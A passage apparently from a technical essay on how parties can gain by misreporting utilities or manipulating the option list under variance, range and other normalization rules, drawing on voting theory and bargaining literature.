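| Equal | 100, 70, 50, 0 | 100% |
| 2 times | 100, 58, 47, 0 | 99% |
| 4 times | 100, 39, 41, 0 | 94% |
| 11 times | 100, 0, 31, 3 | 71% |
| Only A and B can tie | 100, 0, 50, 50 | 29% |

Honesty is nearly optimal when the inequality is mild. When the A–B race is twice as likely to be close as any other, the voter's best report understates B by 12 points, but gains only about 1% over an honest one. The best report puts B below C once the ratio passes 3.7, and below D, the candidate this voter likes least, once it passes 10.3.

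In the last row, the best scores are proportional to 1, −1, 0, 0. If the whole weight of 1 is on the A–B pair, a ballot's gain is the true difference between A and B, 30 points, times the number of standard deviations by which the ballot separates them. The gain is still in utility points times standard deviations. The reversed ballot separates A and B by 2.83 standard deviations and gains 84.9. The best ballot that never puts a less liked candidate above a more liked one places A at the top and the other three level at the bottom. It separates A and B by 2.31 standard deviations and gains 69.3. The honest ballot separates them by 0.82 and gains 24.7.

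The reversal happens because the variance is fixed. Separating A and B uses variance, and so does moving C or D away from the mean. Since C and D cannot win, the voter puts them exactly at the mean, which is above B, to leave as much variance as possible for separating A and B. The range rule doesn't limit variance, so a voter with the same beliefs can give A 100 and everyone else 0. This separates A and B as far as the scale allows and puts no candidate above one the voter prefers. Reversals can also be useful under the range rule, as in Smith's case of two liberals and two conservatives, but that case requires two separate close races, while one is enough under the variance rule.

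Beliefs this lopsided are normal in large elections with polls. The honesty result relies on a formula that is linear only if one report makes little difference to the totals, which is a fair assumption when there are many voters. But in Smith's model, the candidates' chances of winning become very unequal in large electorates with polls. Some close races then become more likely than others, which weakens the honesty result.

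### When one party knows the other's report

The linear formula is less reliable with few parties, and a well-informed party can gain more than the formula implies. In the two-region example, B's true utility is 0 if A takes both regions, 40 if A takes only R1, 60 if A takes only R2, and 100 if B takes both. If both parties report honestly under the variance rule, B gets R2, worth 40.

Suppose that B knows A's report and submits 0, 20, 40 and 100 instead.

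| Division | A's score | B's score after misreporting | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A takes both | 1.21 | −1.07 | 0.14 |
| A takes R1, B takes R2 | 0.73 | −0.53 | 0.19 |
| A takes R2, B takes R1 | −0.73 | 0.00 | −0.73 |
| B takes both | −1.21 | 1.60 | 0.39 |

B now gets both regions and A gets nothing. By understating the value of the divisions that give it only one region, B lowers the mean of its report and raises its favorite division from 1.39 to 1.60 standard deviations above that mean. B could not have done this under the range rule. Its strongest report there gives the last division a 1 and all others a 0, which only ties the last division with the first, in which A takes everything.

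B's misreport values the two regions at 100 together but only 60 when their separate values are added. A rule could require the value of a bundle to equal the sum of its parts. B could then no longer take both regions from A, but it could still claim that R2 is worthless and report 0, 0, 100 and 100. This gets it R1, worth 60. The variance rule therefore gives much less protection than Merrill's example suggests when two or three value systems know each other well.

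### Do shared beliefs save the result?

Abram Demski, who works on AI alignment theory, argues that variance normalization is strategy-proof if all voters share the same beliefs about how probable the outcomes are. He thinks this is probably the best any voting method can achieve. This property is weaker than strategy-proofness in the usual sense, which makes no assumption about beliefs.

The assumption isn't sufficient as stated, because even if all voters agreed that only A and B can win, Merrill's voter would still do best to put B below D. The claim is correct if the rule also uses the shared beliefs to compute the variance. Demski may have intended this, since he points out that the variance of a utility function is defined only relative to some probabilities for the outcomes. The rule would give each option i a weight w(i), with the weights adding up to 1, and use these weights to compute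 each party's mean and variance. If the chance that i and j tie is proportional to w(i) · w(j), the expected gain is proportional to the weighted covariance between the report and the true utilities. The earlier proof then applies unchanged, so honesty is best.

A party whose own beliefs correspond to different weights, w′(i), has a different best report. Its score for option i should be proportional to

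(w′(i) / w(i)) · (u(i) − m′),

where m′ is the mean of its utilities under its own weights. An option that the party considers twice as likely as the rule assumes should therefore get twice the distance from the mean. Suppose the rule gives all four candidates equal weights, but Merrill's voter gives A and B 45% each and C and D 5% each. The best ballot is then 100 for A, 0 for B, 19 for C and 1 for D. The voter's second choice is at the bottom again, although this voter doesn't consider any candidate hopeless.

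Demski reports that Jameson Quinn, a specialist in voting theory, warned him rather strongly against variance normalization. Quinn argued that shared beliefs about election outcomes are far from the truth in practice, and that the strategic voting it encourages is particularly bad compared with other normalizations. Demski says he did not understand the full justification but came away thinking range normalization was probably better in practice, because it reduces to approval voting, which he considers a good method. He also argues that a voting method should ultimately be judged by how good its outcomes are for the voters, rather than by its resistance to strategy.

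The ranking reversal may be part of what Quinn had in mind. Suppose that 48 of 100 voters have Merrill's utilities, another 48 have the same utilities with A and B exchanged, and the remaining four care only about D. The first 96 all expect a close race between A and B and vote accordingly. Under the variance rule, their scores for A and B cancel out and they give C and D zeros, so the other four voters are enough to elect D, whom the 96 like least. Under the range rule, the same beliefs lead 48 voters to support only A and 48 to support only B, while D gets four votes. Under the variance rule, the 96 would learn that A and B are not the only candidates who matter, but only after a disastrous result. Under the range rule, their mistaken beliefs would have done no harm.

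Some evidence points the other way. Merrill applied optimal strategies to a survey in which people rated candidates on a thermometer scale, and the z-score rule gave results very similar to those of approval voting and the Borda count, which awards points by rank. All three differed greatly from ordinary one-vote elections and were much less sensitive to candidates withdrawing. Even so, Merrill argued that voters could most easily work out their best ballot under approval voting, and he later recommended the standard-score rule "only for a mathematically knowledgeable electorate".

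Quadratic voting, where the cost of votes grows with the square of their number, has the same mathematical form and similar conditions for honesty. Electowiki's *Cumulative voting* describes honesty as the best vote for people with no information about the other voters. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) notes that Lalley and Weyl's central result assumes voters agree on the chance that an extra vote matters.

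### Can a normalization allow for different beliefs?

Demski left open whether some variant of variance normalization could account for differing beliefs and so make honesty best for everyone. An obvious candidate is to let each party submit its own weights and to use those to compute its variance. A party that submitted its true weights would then do best to report its true utilities, but it would have a reason to lie about the weights. A voter might be sure that only A and B can win. If the voter honestly gave them a weight of one half each, the rule would place them 2 units apart. If the voter instead claimed weights of only 5% each, the rule could place them 6.3 units apart with the same variance. The voter would gain more from this lie about the odds than from the lie about values that the rule was meant to prevent.

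Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider a related objection, that people with different prior beliefs would need different variances. They reply that this creates no new problem. When people disagree about probabilities, no coherent way of combining their preferences always respects the ones they share, so anyone combining preferences already has to assume one fixed set of probabilities. This is a reasonable defence of the rule as a standard of fairness, but it doesn't show that honesty is the best report, because parties choose their reports by their own beliefs, whatever probabilities the rule adopts.

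Results are more encouraging when the options are symmetric, meaning that nothing known beforehand distinguishes one from another. *Ordinal versus cardinal voting rules* (Kim, 2017) studies voters with independent private values who choose among at least three options without payments. Under symmetry, essentially every efficient rule that uses only rankings is incentive compatible. Kim also constructs an incentive-compatible rule that uses strength of preference and achieves higher total utility than any ranking rule. A group can therefore use information about intensity without giving its members a reason to distort it when nobody knows which options are ahead, but polls, past decisions and published positions remove that condition.

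Armstrong's work on normalization has also not produced a rule that makes honesty the best report. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* states, without proof, that any normalization immune to lying must either be dictatorial or sometimes select an outcome that every party would agree to improve on. In that post, Armstrong prefers equalizing the gap between the best option and the average one, reasoning that an agent's job is to move the world from a random outcome to the best one. That rule is one of the two that did worst in the comparison above.

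He also objects that variance depends on details everyone considers irrelevant. Suppose one party cares only about what happens in a situation with probability 1/2, another cares only about what happens in the alternative situation, and both have the same amount at stake. Their expected utilities have the same variance over all possible plans. Now suppose the second situation is divided into two equally likely versions that differ only in the colour of the ink on a document, and plans specify an action for each version. The variance of the second party's expected utility falls by half, so the variance rule scales up its numbers by a factor of about 1.4. The range rule is unaffected. Under the variance rule, a party could therefore gain by insisting on finer descriptions of the situations it cares about, without misstating any of its preferences.

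In *Normalising utility as willingness to pay*, Armstrong reinterprets most normalizations as prices. For instance, the range rule divides a party's utilities by the amount of utility the party would give up to take control of the decision from an enemy who wants the worst for it. A party that understates this price therefore makes all its normalized utilities larger. Armstrong concedes in a footnote that the scheme gives parties an incentive to lie, but calls the problem "unavoidable in bargaining anyway". Variance normalization does not fit the scheme because variance depends on squares.

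Armstrong also proposes a method based on random dictatorship, which draws a party by lot and carries out its favourite option. No party can gain by lying about its favourite in this lottery. Armstrong divides each party's utilities by the difference between its utility from its favourite option and its average utility from the lottery, then maximizes the weighted sum. This method has the advantage of ignoring duplicated options and options that nobody would choose, but Armstrong acknowledges that parties can still gain by lying about their utilities.

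For example, suppose party 1 has a weight of 60% and utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0 for options X, Z and Y, while party 2 has a weight of 40% and utilities of 0, 0.95 and 1. If both report honestly, Z wins with a total of 1.53 against 1.50 for X. If party 1 instead reports 0.5 for Z, Z's total falls to 1.38 and party 1 gets X, its favourite. The procedure also counts weight twice, because a party with a high chance of winning the lottery has a small gap, which scales up its utilities. With weights of 90% and 10%, the first party has 81 times the second's influence on the choice between their favourites, rather than the 9 times that their weights imply. A party that could overstate its weight would therefore gain more here than under a rule that counted weight once.

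## When does it pay to name, hide or invent extreme options?

Because each party's scale depends on the option set, a party can gain influence by adding an extreme outcome to the set or keeping one out, even if it reports every value truthfully. Whether adding or excluding an outcome increases its influence depends on what the normalization rule equalizes across parties.

### Claiming vast stakes when parties share a reference point

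One way to compare parties is to pick a change they supposedly value alike, such as saving one life, and rescale every report so that this change is worth 1. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* gives an example of how this can go wrong. A decision-maker is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism and gives the remaining 0.0001% to a near-absolutist view, on which one may lie only for a benefit as great as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If a life has the same value on both theories, a lie does 10¹⁰⁰ units of harm on the near-absolutist view. Multiplied by a credence of one in a million, that is still 10⁹⁴ units, so the decision-maker may not lie even to save billions of people.

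Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use this case to argue that "fanatical" theories should not dominate a decision. They do not discuss dishonest parties, but under the same arithmetic a party gains by claiming vast stakes. The rule fixes only one difference in each report, so a party can multiply all its other numbers by ten. It could get the same effect by claiming that saving a life matters to it only a tenth as much as it really does. The range rule caps every report at 1, but this rule has no cap, so rivals can keep answering each other with larger claims.

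### Hiding one's own extremes

The range rule reverses the incentive. Suppose a party values three options at 10, 8 and 0. Its normalized utilities are 1, 0.8 and 0, so the first two options are 0.2 apart. If the list also contains an option that the party values at −90, its range grows from 10 to 100 and the gap shrinks to 0.02. The party loses nine-tenths of its influence over the choice between the first two options by admitting that something much worse is possible.

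The absolutist who forbids lying to a murderer benefits from the same effect. In that example, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues let the utilitarian scale run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. One family's lives are such a tiny part of that range that the lie remains forbidden even if the credence in absolutism is only 0.000001%. If the two theories were parties, the utilitarian's representative would want a list of options with nothing worse than the family's death. But if the rule compared parties by the value of saving one life, the same representative would want to mention the ten billion lives of agony.

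A party that hides an extreme also removes information that the others need. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) discusses a case in which four of five kindergarten children prefer x to y, because x gives each of them 1,001 toys instead of 1,000. The fifth child has a fatal illness that only y would cure. If x and y are the only options, each child's preference counts for a full point and x wins by 4 to 1. The result changes if there is also, for each of the first four children, an option under which that child dies and all the others get 1,001 toys. One toy is then a tiny fraction of the range for each of those four, and y wins by almost 5 to 4.

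A representative of any one of the four could reverse this result by keeping only that child's own death off the list. The child's extra toy would count for a full point again, leaving y with slightly less than 4 points against 4 for x. (The case is from the article, but these totals are not.)

A party that can't keep an extreme option off the list can understate it instead. With true utilities of 10, 8, 0 and −90, it can report 0 for the last option, which restores the normalized gap of 0.2 between its top two. Its report then no longer distinguishes between the two worst options, but this does the party no harm if the worst one has no chance of winning. The range rule already rewards this kind of misreport over a fixed option set.

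### Proposing options that are extreme for rivals

A party can use the same mechanism against a rival. Suppose B values x at 10 and y at 0, while A values y at 1 and x at 0. With only these two options, each party gives its favourite one point under the range rule, so the options tie. They also tie under the variance rule. A then proposes a third option, W, which B values at −90 and A at 0.

| Option | Value to A | Value to B | Sum, range rule | Sum, variance rule |
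|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| y | 1 | 0 | 1.90 | 2.01 |
| W | 0 | −90 | 0.00 | −2.12 |

Under the range rule, B's score for y rises from 0 to 0.9, because y is now close to B's best option, and y wins by 1.9 to 1. y also wins under the variance rule, because B's gap between x and y falls from 2 standard deviations to 0.22, while A's rises slightly, from 2 to 2.12. Neither party has lied, and W never had a chance of winning.

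The worse W is for A's rivals, the more of them A can outvote. Under the range rule, nine parties with B's utilities would give x 9 points and y 8.1, and A's single point would lift y to 9.1, so y would win. This works only if A doesn't mind W too much. If A valued W at −9, the range rule would shrink A's gap between x and y to 0.1, the same as B's, and with a single rival the options would tie again.

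An option that B would love also stretches B's scale, but it is riskier to propose. Suppose that instead of W, A proposes V, which B values at 110 and A values at 0. B's score for x drops to 0.09, but V gets a full point from B and ties with y.

B can defend itself by falsely giving W and y the same score, which restores the tie between x and y under both rules. The attack therefore works mainly against parties that report honestly. Under the variance rule, B can even make x win by rating W halfway between x and y. If A does the same, all three options tie, and W could be chosen even though it was only meant to change B's scale.

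Under the range rule, only options outside some party's existing range can have these effects. Peitler and Schlag call an option comparable to a list if each party is indifferent between it and some lottery over the list. Adding or removing a comparable option does not change how the range rule ranks the others, but it can change how the variance rule ranks them. Suppose A adds sixteen options that it values midway between x and y, while B considers eight of them equivalent to x and eight equivalent to y. The gap between x and y stays at 2 standard deviations for B but rises from 2 to 6 for A, so y wins. A party can therefore gain under the variance rule just by adding options that its rivals feel strongly about and it does not.

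The range rule faces the same problem in elections, where it is known as normalized range voting. *Normalized Range Voting Broadly Resists Control* (2010) studies the problem of deciding whether adding at most k candidates from a pool of possible "spoilers" can make a favoured candidate the only winner. It also covers deleting candidates and preventing a particular candidate from winning. In this literature, a rule "resists" control if working out how to control it is computationally hard in the worst case. That hardness gives little protection when the list is short. A needed only one addition, and even ten possible additions give only 1,024 combinations to try.

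### One decision or all of them

These attacks rely on narrow normalization, which rescales utilities over the options in the current decision. Whoever controls the agenda can exploit it even without inventing an option. The next table adapts a proof by Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, with ten parties in place of their three theories.

| Parties | Value of P | Value of Q | Value of R |
|---|---|---|---|
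| Four | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Three | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Three | 1 | 2 | 0 |

When a group compares two options at a time, every narrow rule is a majority vote. Q beats P by seven to three, R beats Q by seven to three, and P beats R by six to four. A chair who wants P can put Q against R first and then the winner against P. If the chair starts with P and Q instead, R wins, and if the chair starts with P and R, Q wins.

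Under broad normalization, which covers all the decisions that might arise, adding W to today's list doesn't change B's scale, and the order of the comparisons no longer matters. But a party can now gain by claiming that today's decision is its rare high-stakes one, and the other parties can't easily check this. Suppose a party expects 100 equally likely decisions and cares equally about each. If it reports this honestly, its normalized range is 1 in every decision. If it claims that today's decision matters eleven times as much as any other, its range is 10 today and 0.91 in each of the other 99.

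The party loses nothing by exaggerating today if it can make the same claim tomorrow about tomorrow's decision. But if it has to submit one report for all 100 decisions, gaining extra influence today reduces its influence over each of the others by 9%. A budget that ties decisions together discourages exaggeration by forcing this kind of trade-off.

Peitler and Schlag prove that a designer cannot avoid this trade-off completely. They show that no rule for ranking options, and lotteries over them, can meet five conditions at once. The first three are that the rule satisfies the axioms of expected utility, respects unanimous preferences and treats all individuals alike. The other two, which they find in Arrow's work, are that preferences about options not on the menu make no difference and that removing an option from the menu does not change the ranking of the rest.

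If the condition about removing options applies only to comparable ones, the range rule over the current menu is the only rule left. A similar weakening of the condition about preferences off the menu leaves only the range rule over all possible options. Both results require at least 2n + 4 possible options for n individuals. Peitler and Schlag do not analyse strategy, but their theorem implies that under any rule with the first three properties, changes to the menu, reports about options that nobody can currently choose, or both can affect the ranking. Lying about an unavailable option is especially safe, because the party doesn't risk having that option imposed on it.

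### Which defences work?

A fixed option list has some theoretical support, since rescaling over all possible options stops changes to the menu from affecting the ranking. Gonczarowski and Segev (2024) note in *Quantifying Inefficiency* that Dhillon and Mertens similarly assume a set large enough to include each person's best and worst alternatives. But someone still has to decide which options count as possible. Peitler and Schlag warn that a planner who can tailor the context to each application can justify almost any decision, and they recommend choosing between their two rules rather than designing new ones for each case.

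The result can depend heavily on which options are listed, as an example from Peitler and Schlag shows. A seller with no production costs charges students $20 and adults $35. If the law requires a single price, it charges everyone $30. Consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they pay, falls from $10,000 to $2,500 for students and rises from $61,250 to $80,000 for adults. Peitler and Schlag rescale each group's surplus over all possible prices from zero upwards. On that scale, the single price lowers students' surplus by 0.19 and raises adults' by only 0.08, so separate prices rank higher if there are equally many students and adults.

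The adults can gain by hiding an extreme option that would be very good for them. Suppose they persuade everyone that adult prices below $30 are unrealistic and should not be on the list. Their best possible surplus falls from $245,000 to $80,000, and the single price is now worth 0.23 to them. This exceeds the students' loss, so the single price wins.

These examples suggest, but don't establish, that a neutral person should propose the options. A mediator with no interest in the outcome has no reason to invent W or to fill the list with options that matter only to one side. But a mediator can't recognize such an option without knowing what the parties value, and the obvious way to find out is to ask them. A could then present W as a useful worst case for comparison. In the pricing example, a neutral person could reasonably defend either list, though each favours one group.

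Excluding options that nobody would choose has more formal support. Gonczarowski and Segev rescale each person's utilities over the Pareto frontier, the set of options and lotteries that cannot be improved for one person without making someone else worse off. They prove that adding or removing dominated options then has no effect. Arrow criticized the range rule in 1951 for lacking this property, calling it "extremely unsatisfactory". In the example with A and B, x dominates W because B prefers x and A is indifferent, so W drops out and the tie between x and y returns.

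However, A can keep W on the frontier by pretending to like it slightly more than y. If A reports 1.01 for W, 1 for y and 0 for x, y wins with 1.89 points against 1 each for W and x. The lie carries little risk for A, since W is far from winning. This does not contradict Gonczarowski and Segev's results, because they assume that preferences are known and intend their scale for measurement and policy discussion rather than as a voting rule.

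In bargaining, Peitler and Schlag exclude every option that some party likes less than its fallback, which is what it gets without an agreement. They then measure each party's gains on a scale from its fallback to its best remaining option. If B prefers its fallback to W, this excludes W whatever A says about it. But parties can lie about their fallbacks too. Suppose no agreement is worth 0 to both parties, one deal is worth 10 to A and 2 to B, and another is worth 4 to A and 8 to B. If both are honest, the second deal wins because its normalized gains add up to 1.4, compared with 1.25 for the first. If A claims that its fallback is worth 5, the second deal is excluded and A gets 10 instead of 4, but if B also claims a fallback worth 5, no deal is left.

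The last defence is to agree in advance on how likely each option is to come up, as broad normalization requires. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose using the decision-maker's fundamental prior, the probabilities she would assign before seeing any evidence. If the rule used her current beliefs instead, her scales would change as she learned and made decisions. There could then be cases where she should pick one option even though, having picked it, she would wish she had picked another. This supports fixing the prior for a single person, but the idea that rival parties could agree on one is only an inference from that argument.

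The parties would have good reason to argue about how likely each kind of decision is. Suppose a party's range is 100 in one kind of decision and 1 in all others. If the agreed chance of the high-stakes kind is 10%, the party's expected range is 10.9. If the party persuades the others that the chance is only 1%, its expected range falls to 1.99, and its influence in every decision becomes about five and a half times as large. Agreeing on the chances early does not remove this incentive, because each party already knows where its own stakes are high.

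## What allocation results when every party exaggerates?

When all parties misreport at once, their reports can settle into a Nash equilibrium. Under several rules, one such equilibrium leads to the division that the parties would reach by trading in a market with equal budgets. Joel Sobel's *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (1981) proves this for two parties who divide any number of goods under one of a class of bargaining rules. His *Manipulation of preferences and relative utilitarianism* (2001) proves it for n parties under the range rule. In both papers, the parties may report any utility function that is increasing and concave, meaning that each further share of a good adds no more than the share before it. More precisely, the papers show that any constrained equal-income competitive equilibrium for the true utilities is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium of the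 reporting game.

### The two regions as a market

Suppose A and B each have a budget of 1 and can buy fractions of the regions at prices of 1.2 for all of R1 and 0.8 for all of R2. A values the regions at 80 and 20, so a unit of money buys it 66.7 points of value in R1 but only 25 in R2. A spends its whole budget on R1 and receives five sixths of the region. B values the regions at 60 and 40 and gets 50 points per unit of money from either, so it is willing to buy what is left, paying 0.2 for one sixth of R1 and 0.8 for all of R2.

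This division is worth 66.7 to A and 50 to B, or 116.7 in total. Honest reports under the range rule gave them 80 and 40, or 120 in total. Half of each region would also be worth 50 to B. With equal budgets, every party can obtain an equal share of everything, so no party ends up worse off than under an equal division.

The word "constrained" means that no party may ask for more than the whole supply of a good. This limit makes many more divisions possible. At prices of 1.5 for R1 and 0.5 for R2, for example, B would like to spend its whole budget on two units of R2. Since there is only one, B buys it for 0.5 and spends the rest on a third of R1, while A buys the other two thirds. The market clears again, as it does at every price for R1 between 1.2 and 1.6 if the two prices add up to 2.

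| Price of R1 | Price of R2 | A's share of R1 | Value to A | Value to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 5/6 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 116.7 |
| 1.4 | 0.6 | 5/7 | 57.1 | 57.1 | 114.3 |
| 1.6 | 0.4 | 5/8 | 50.0 | 62.5 | 112.5 |

Only the division in the top row is still an equilibrium if parties can ask for more than the supply. Sobel's theorems cover all the divisions in the table, so for this example they give a range of possible outcomes but don't determine which one will occur.

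### Each report sets prices for the other party

The bargaining rules in Sobel's 1981 paper show most clearly why such a division can be stable. They include the Nash solution, which maximizes the product of the parties' utilities, and the Raiffa–Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could get. With two parties, both solutions guarantee each party at least half of the total value it reports.

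Suppose B reports 60 and 40. Whatever A reports, B will get a bundle worth at least 50 by B's reported values, so A's bundle can be worth at most 50 by those values. The bundle A likes best within this limit is five sixths of R1. A can get it by also reporting 60 and 40, which understates how much it wants R1. If both parties report the same values, B faces the same limit of 50.

When reports are identical, many divisions tie, so the parties' strategies in the 1981 paper include a way of breaking ties. In *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002), each party names a division, and the rule selects the average of these if it is among the tied ones. The paper extends the result to any number of parties and to every bargaining rule that wastes nothing and leaves no party worse off, by its own report, than with its initial share. Lahiri (1989), in *Coalitional Fairness and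 Distortion of Utilities*, finds that equal-income competitive divisions are also equilibrium outcomes for any finite number of parties under a family of "coalitionally fair" rules.

The converse needs more assumptions. According to Kıbrıs, if two parties report linear utilities in equilibrium, the result is always a constrained competitive division. The proof first shows that both must report the same relative values, then that these values act as prices for both. With more parties, Kıbrıs also assumes that everyone prefers any bundle containing some of every good to any bundle that lacks one. Additive values violate this assumption, since A would rather have most of R1 and none of R2 than a tiny amount of each.

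Gómez's *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility* (2003) notes that Sobel also found equilibria with non-linear reports, and that nobody had characterized the full set. For the range rule, Sobel's 2001 paper gives conditions under which the constrained competitive divisions are the only outcomes of pure-strategy equilibria, where no party chooses its report at random.

Kıbrıs obtains a weaker result for public goods, which all parties enjoy together. The market outcome is then a Lindahl allocation, where each party pays its own price per unit and all want the same quantity at those prices. Lindahl allocations are again equilibrium outcomes, but wasteful equilibria can also exist, even with two parties and linear reports. In one example, each party starts with half a unit of a private good. In equilibrium, they turn 0.7 units into the public good and leave 0.3 with party 1, although both would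 prefer 0.8 and 0.2 under the utilities Kıbrıs specifies. The example uses an artificial bargaining rule that switches abruptly from favouring one party to favouring the other.

### Under the range rule, parties need curved reports

This price argument does not apply to the range rule. Under that rule, an honest B gets 40, less than the 50 it would get from an equal division, so the rule does not provide the guarantee the argument relies on. The result for the range rule therefore depends on Sobel's 2001 theorem and its assumption that the parties can report curved utilities.

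Suppose the parties can only divide points between the two regions, as under the points rule. Each tries to outbid the other on R1 until both have put all 100 points there. If the rule splits tied regions equally, each party gets half of each region, worth 50 to it. If one party moved points to R2, it would get only R2, which is worth 20 to A and 40 to B, so neither gains by moving. The total value is 100, so exaggeration has eliminated the whole benefit of the parties' different values.

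With curved reports, a party can also claim that it will be satisfied before it owns everything. Suppose B reports that all of R1 is worth 1.2 and all of R2 is worth 0.8, but that its utility stops rising once it reaches 1. If A's bundle costs more than 1 at those prices, B holds less than its cap. Moving a small fraction f of A's bundle to B would then lower A's reported utility by at most f, because that utility is concave, starts at 0 and never exceeds 1. It would raise B's reported utility by more than f, as long as f is small enough to keep B within its cap. The rule will therefore never give A a bundle that costs more than 1, whatever A reports. If A submits the same report as B, neither can exceed a budget of 1, and every division that gives each party a bundle costing exactly 1 reaches the highest possible sum, 2. The market division is one of these, and neither party can get a bundle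 it likes better by changing its report.

These reports are an illustration and do not come from Sobel's paper. They assume that a function that levels off counts as increasing. The same construction works for n parties. If one party's bundle costs more than 1, the others' bundles together cost less than n − 1, so at least one of those parties is below its cap.

The 2001 theorem therefore applies to the two-region example if the regions are divisible and the parties report utilities for whole bundles, with a suitable tie-breaking rule. It does not apply if each party submits only one number per region or if the regions are indivisible.

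### Misreporting attitudes to risk

Parties can also misreport when everyone already knows how they rank the outcomes. Two parties dividing money both want more of it, but they can still lie about how quickly the value of an extra dollar declines for them. A party whose utility function flattens out is risk-averse, so it prefers a sure half to an even chance of everything or nothing. Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, study this kind of misreporting under the Nash solution. As Gómez summarizes their result, each party's best report is the least risk-averse one allowed, whatever the other party does. If there is one good and reports must be concave, both parties therefore report linear utility and split the good equally.

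The Nash solution maximizes the product of the parties' utilities, so the split depends on proportional gains. If a party's utility flattens out, later shares add little in proportion to what it already has, and they go to the other party. In Gómez's example, the first party gets utility √α from a share α of the resources, and the second gets utility 1 − α from the rest. The product is largest when α is 1/3. The first party can hide its risk aversion by reporting α instead of √α, which raises its share to 1/2. The second party's share falls from 2/3 to 1/2, and it can't use the same lie because its reported utility is already linear.

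Gómez questions why a party willing to lie should limit itself to concave reports. He allows any increasing function, and if the reports don't define a convex bargaining problem, a coin toss decides who gets everything. Neither party then has a report that is always best. In the example, the first party can get any share between 1/4 and 1/2 in equilibrium. If one party can credibly commit first, it chooses the equilibrium and takes as much as it can without making the other prefer the coin toss.

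### Under some rules, parties understate what they want

*Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities* (Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues, 2017) compares two rules for divisible goods. The egalitarian rule scales each party's value for all the goods to 1, then makes the parties' normalized utilities as equal as it can without waste. The competitive rule uses the reports to calculate how a market would divide the goods if all parties had equal incomes. If A and B report honestly, the egalitarian rule gives each of them 57.1, and the competitive rule gives A 66.7 and B 50.

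Under the egalitarian rule, a party can gain from a small lie by raising its reported value for goods it doesn't receive and lowering it for goods it receives in full. Bogomolnaia and colleagues compare this to the familiar bargaining tactic of playing down what one gets and playing up what one gives away. A receives none of R2. If it reports R2 at 30 instead of 20 and is honest about R1, it seems harder to satisfy, and its true value rises from 57.1 to 60.3. B receives all of R2. If it reports R2 at 20 instead of 40, its true value rises from 57.1 to 61.3. The points rule instead rewards a party for overstating the value of a region it hopes to win.

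The competitive rule removes part of this incentive. If a party receives none of a good, its report for that good has no effect until it is high enough to win some. For example, A could raise its report for R2 from 20 to 53 without changing the result. This matters because, as Bogomolnaia and colleagues point out, it is harder to check afterwards how much a party would have valued something it never received.

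Parties can still gain by misreporting the value of goods they do receive, but whether they should overstate or understate that value depends on the other reports. In one three-party example, a party with a true value of α for a good does best by reporting √α, which is more than α if α is below 1 and less if α is above 1. In the two-region example, B can gain by falsely reporting 75 and 25. The competitive rule then sets the prices at 1.5 and 0.5, and B gets 60 instead of 50.

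### How much value is lost?

With two parties and additive values, the ordinary competitive division never loses more than about 6.7% of the highest possible total of normalized values. This bound does not come from Sobel, but it follows from a property that Bogomolnaia and colleagues prove. If x and y are the values that the two parties get in the competitive division, then any other division, with values a and b, satisfies

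a/x + b/y ≤ 2.

Each party also gets at least half of its own total, so x and y are at least 50, and neither a nor b can exceed 100. Within these limits, the maximum of (a + b)/(x + y) is 1.072. The loss is largest when one party cares only about R1 and the other values the regions at about 73 and 27. The honest total is then 127 and the competitive total is 118.5.

The constrained equilibria can be much worse, with losses of up to almost 25%. Suppose A values regions R1 and R2 at 99 and 1, while B values them at 1 and 99. Giving each party its favourite region yields a total value of 198. But under the Nash solution there is also an equilibrium in which both report 99 and 1. B pretends to prefer R1 and gets all of R2 plus nearly half of R1. That share of R1 is worth only 0.5 to B, but A loses 49 points without it, so the total falls to 149.5. A can't do better by changing only its own report,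 because B's high reported value for R1 limits how much of it A can get.

With many parties, even an ordinary competitive equilibrium can have a much lower total than the honest outcome. Suppose there are ten regions and 100 parties. Ten are specialists, each of which cares only about its own region, and the other 90 value all ten regions equally. If everyone reports honestly, the range rule gives each specialist its region, for a total of 1,000 points, and the other 90 parties get nothing. In the competitive equilibrium, each region costs 10, so each party's budget of 1 buys a tenth of a region. That tenth is worth 10 points to a specialist and 1 point to anyone else, for a total of 190.

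Whether this loss is worth preventing depends on why the group chose the range rule. A group that wanted the largest sum would lose 81% of it. But the 90 parties that get nothing when everyone reports honestly would have good reason to prefer the equilibrium, where each gets what an equal division would give it.

### Does a large population solve the problem?

Pivato (2013), in *Statistical utilitarianism*, argues that the practical problems of adding up utilities, strategic misreporting among them, almost disappear in large populations that meet some mild statistical assumptions. He supposes that people's utilities have a true common scale but that nobody knows it. Each person's normalized utility must be multiplied by an unknown intensity to recover the true one. If these intensities are independent, with an average of 1 and a variance below σ², then errors of scale largely cancel. With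 more than

8σ² / (p · δ²)

people, the probability that the range rule's choice falls short of the best average utility by more than δ is below p. For σ² = 1, δ = 0.05 and p = 1%, this requires 320,000 people.

That theorem assumes honest reports. For strategic voters, Pivato relies on Nuñez and Laslier's finding that the range rule turns into approval voting, and then proves that approval voting also comes close to the best total in a large population. He assumes that each person divides the options into good and bad ones and approves exactly the good ones, and that utilities are drawn independently, from one probability distribution for good options and another for bad ones. But strategic voters choose which options to approve partly by which ones they expect to be in contention. Pivato acknowledges that he is assuming honest approval, and replies that strategic voting is generally limited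 under this rule. To address the rest of the problem, he turns to virtual implementation, a family of designs that produce the intended outcome with probability close to one.

The assumption about intensities is stronger than it looks, because for the range rule it means that no identifiable group has systematically more at stake than the others. If the people who would lose their homes all oppose a project, their high intensities do not cancel out, however large the population is.

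The argument doesn't apply to a handful of large parties. With five parties, σ² = 1 and p = 10%, the formula guarantees only that the shortfall is below 4, on a scale where an average party's whole range is 1. Having millions of members in each party doesn't help if one representative reports for all of them. A single decision to exaggerate then shifts the whole party's numbers in the same direction, leaving no independent errors to average out.

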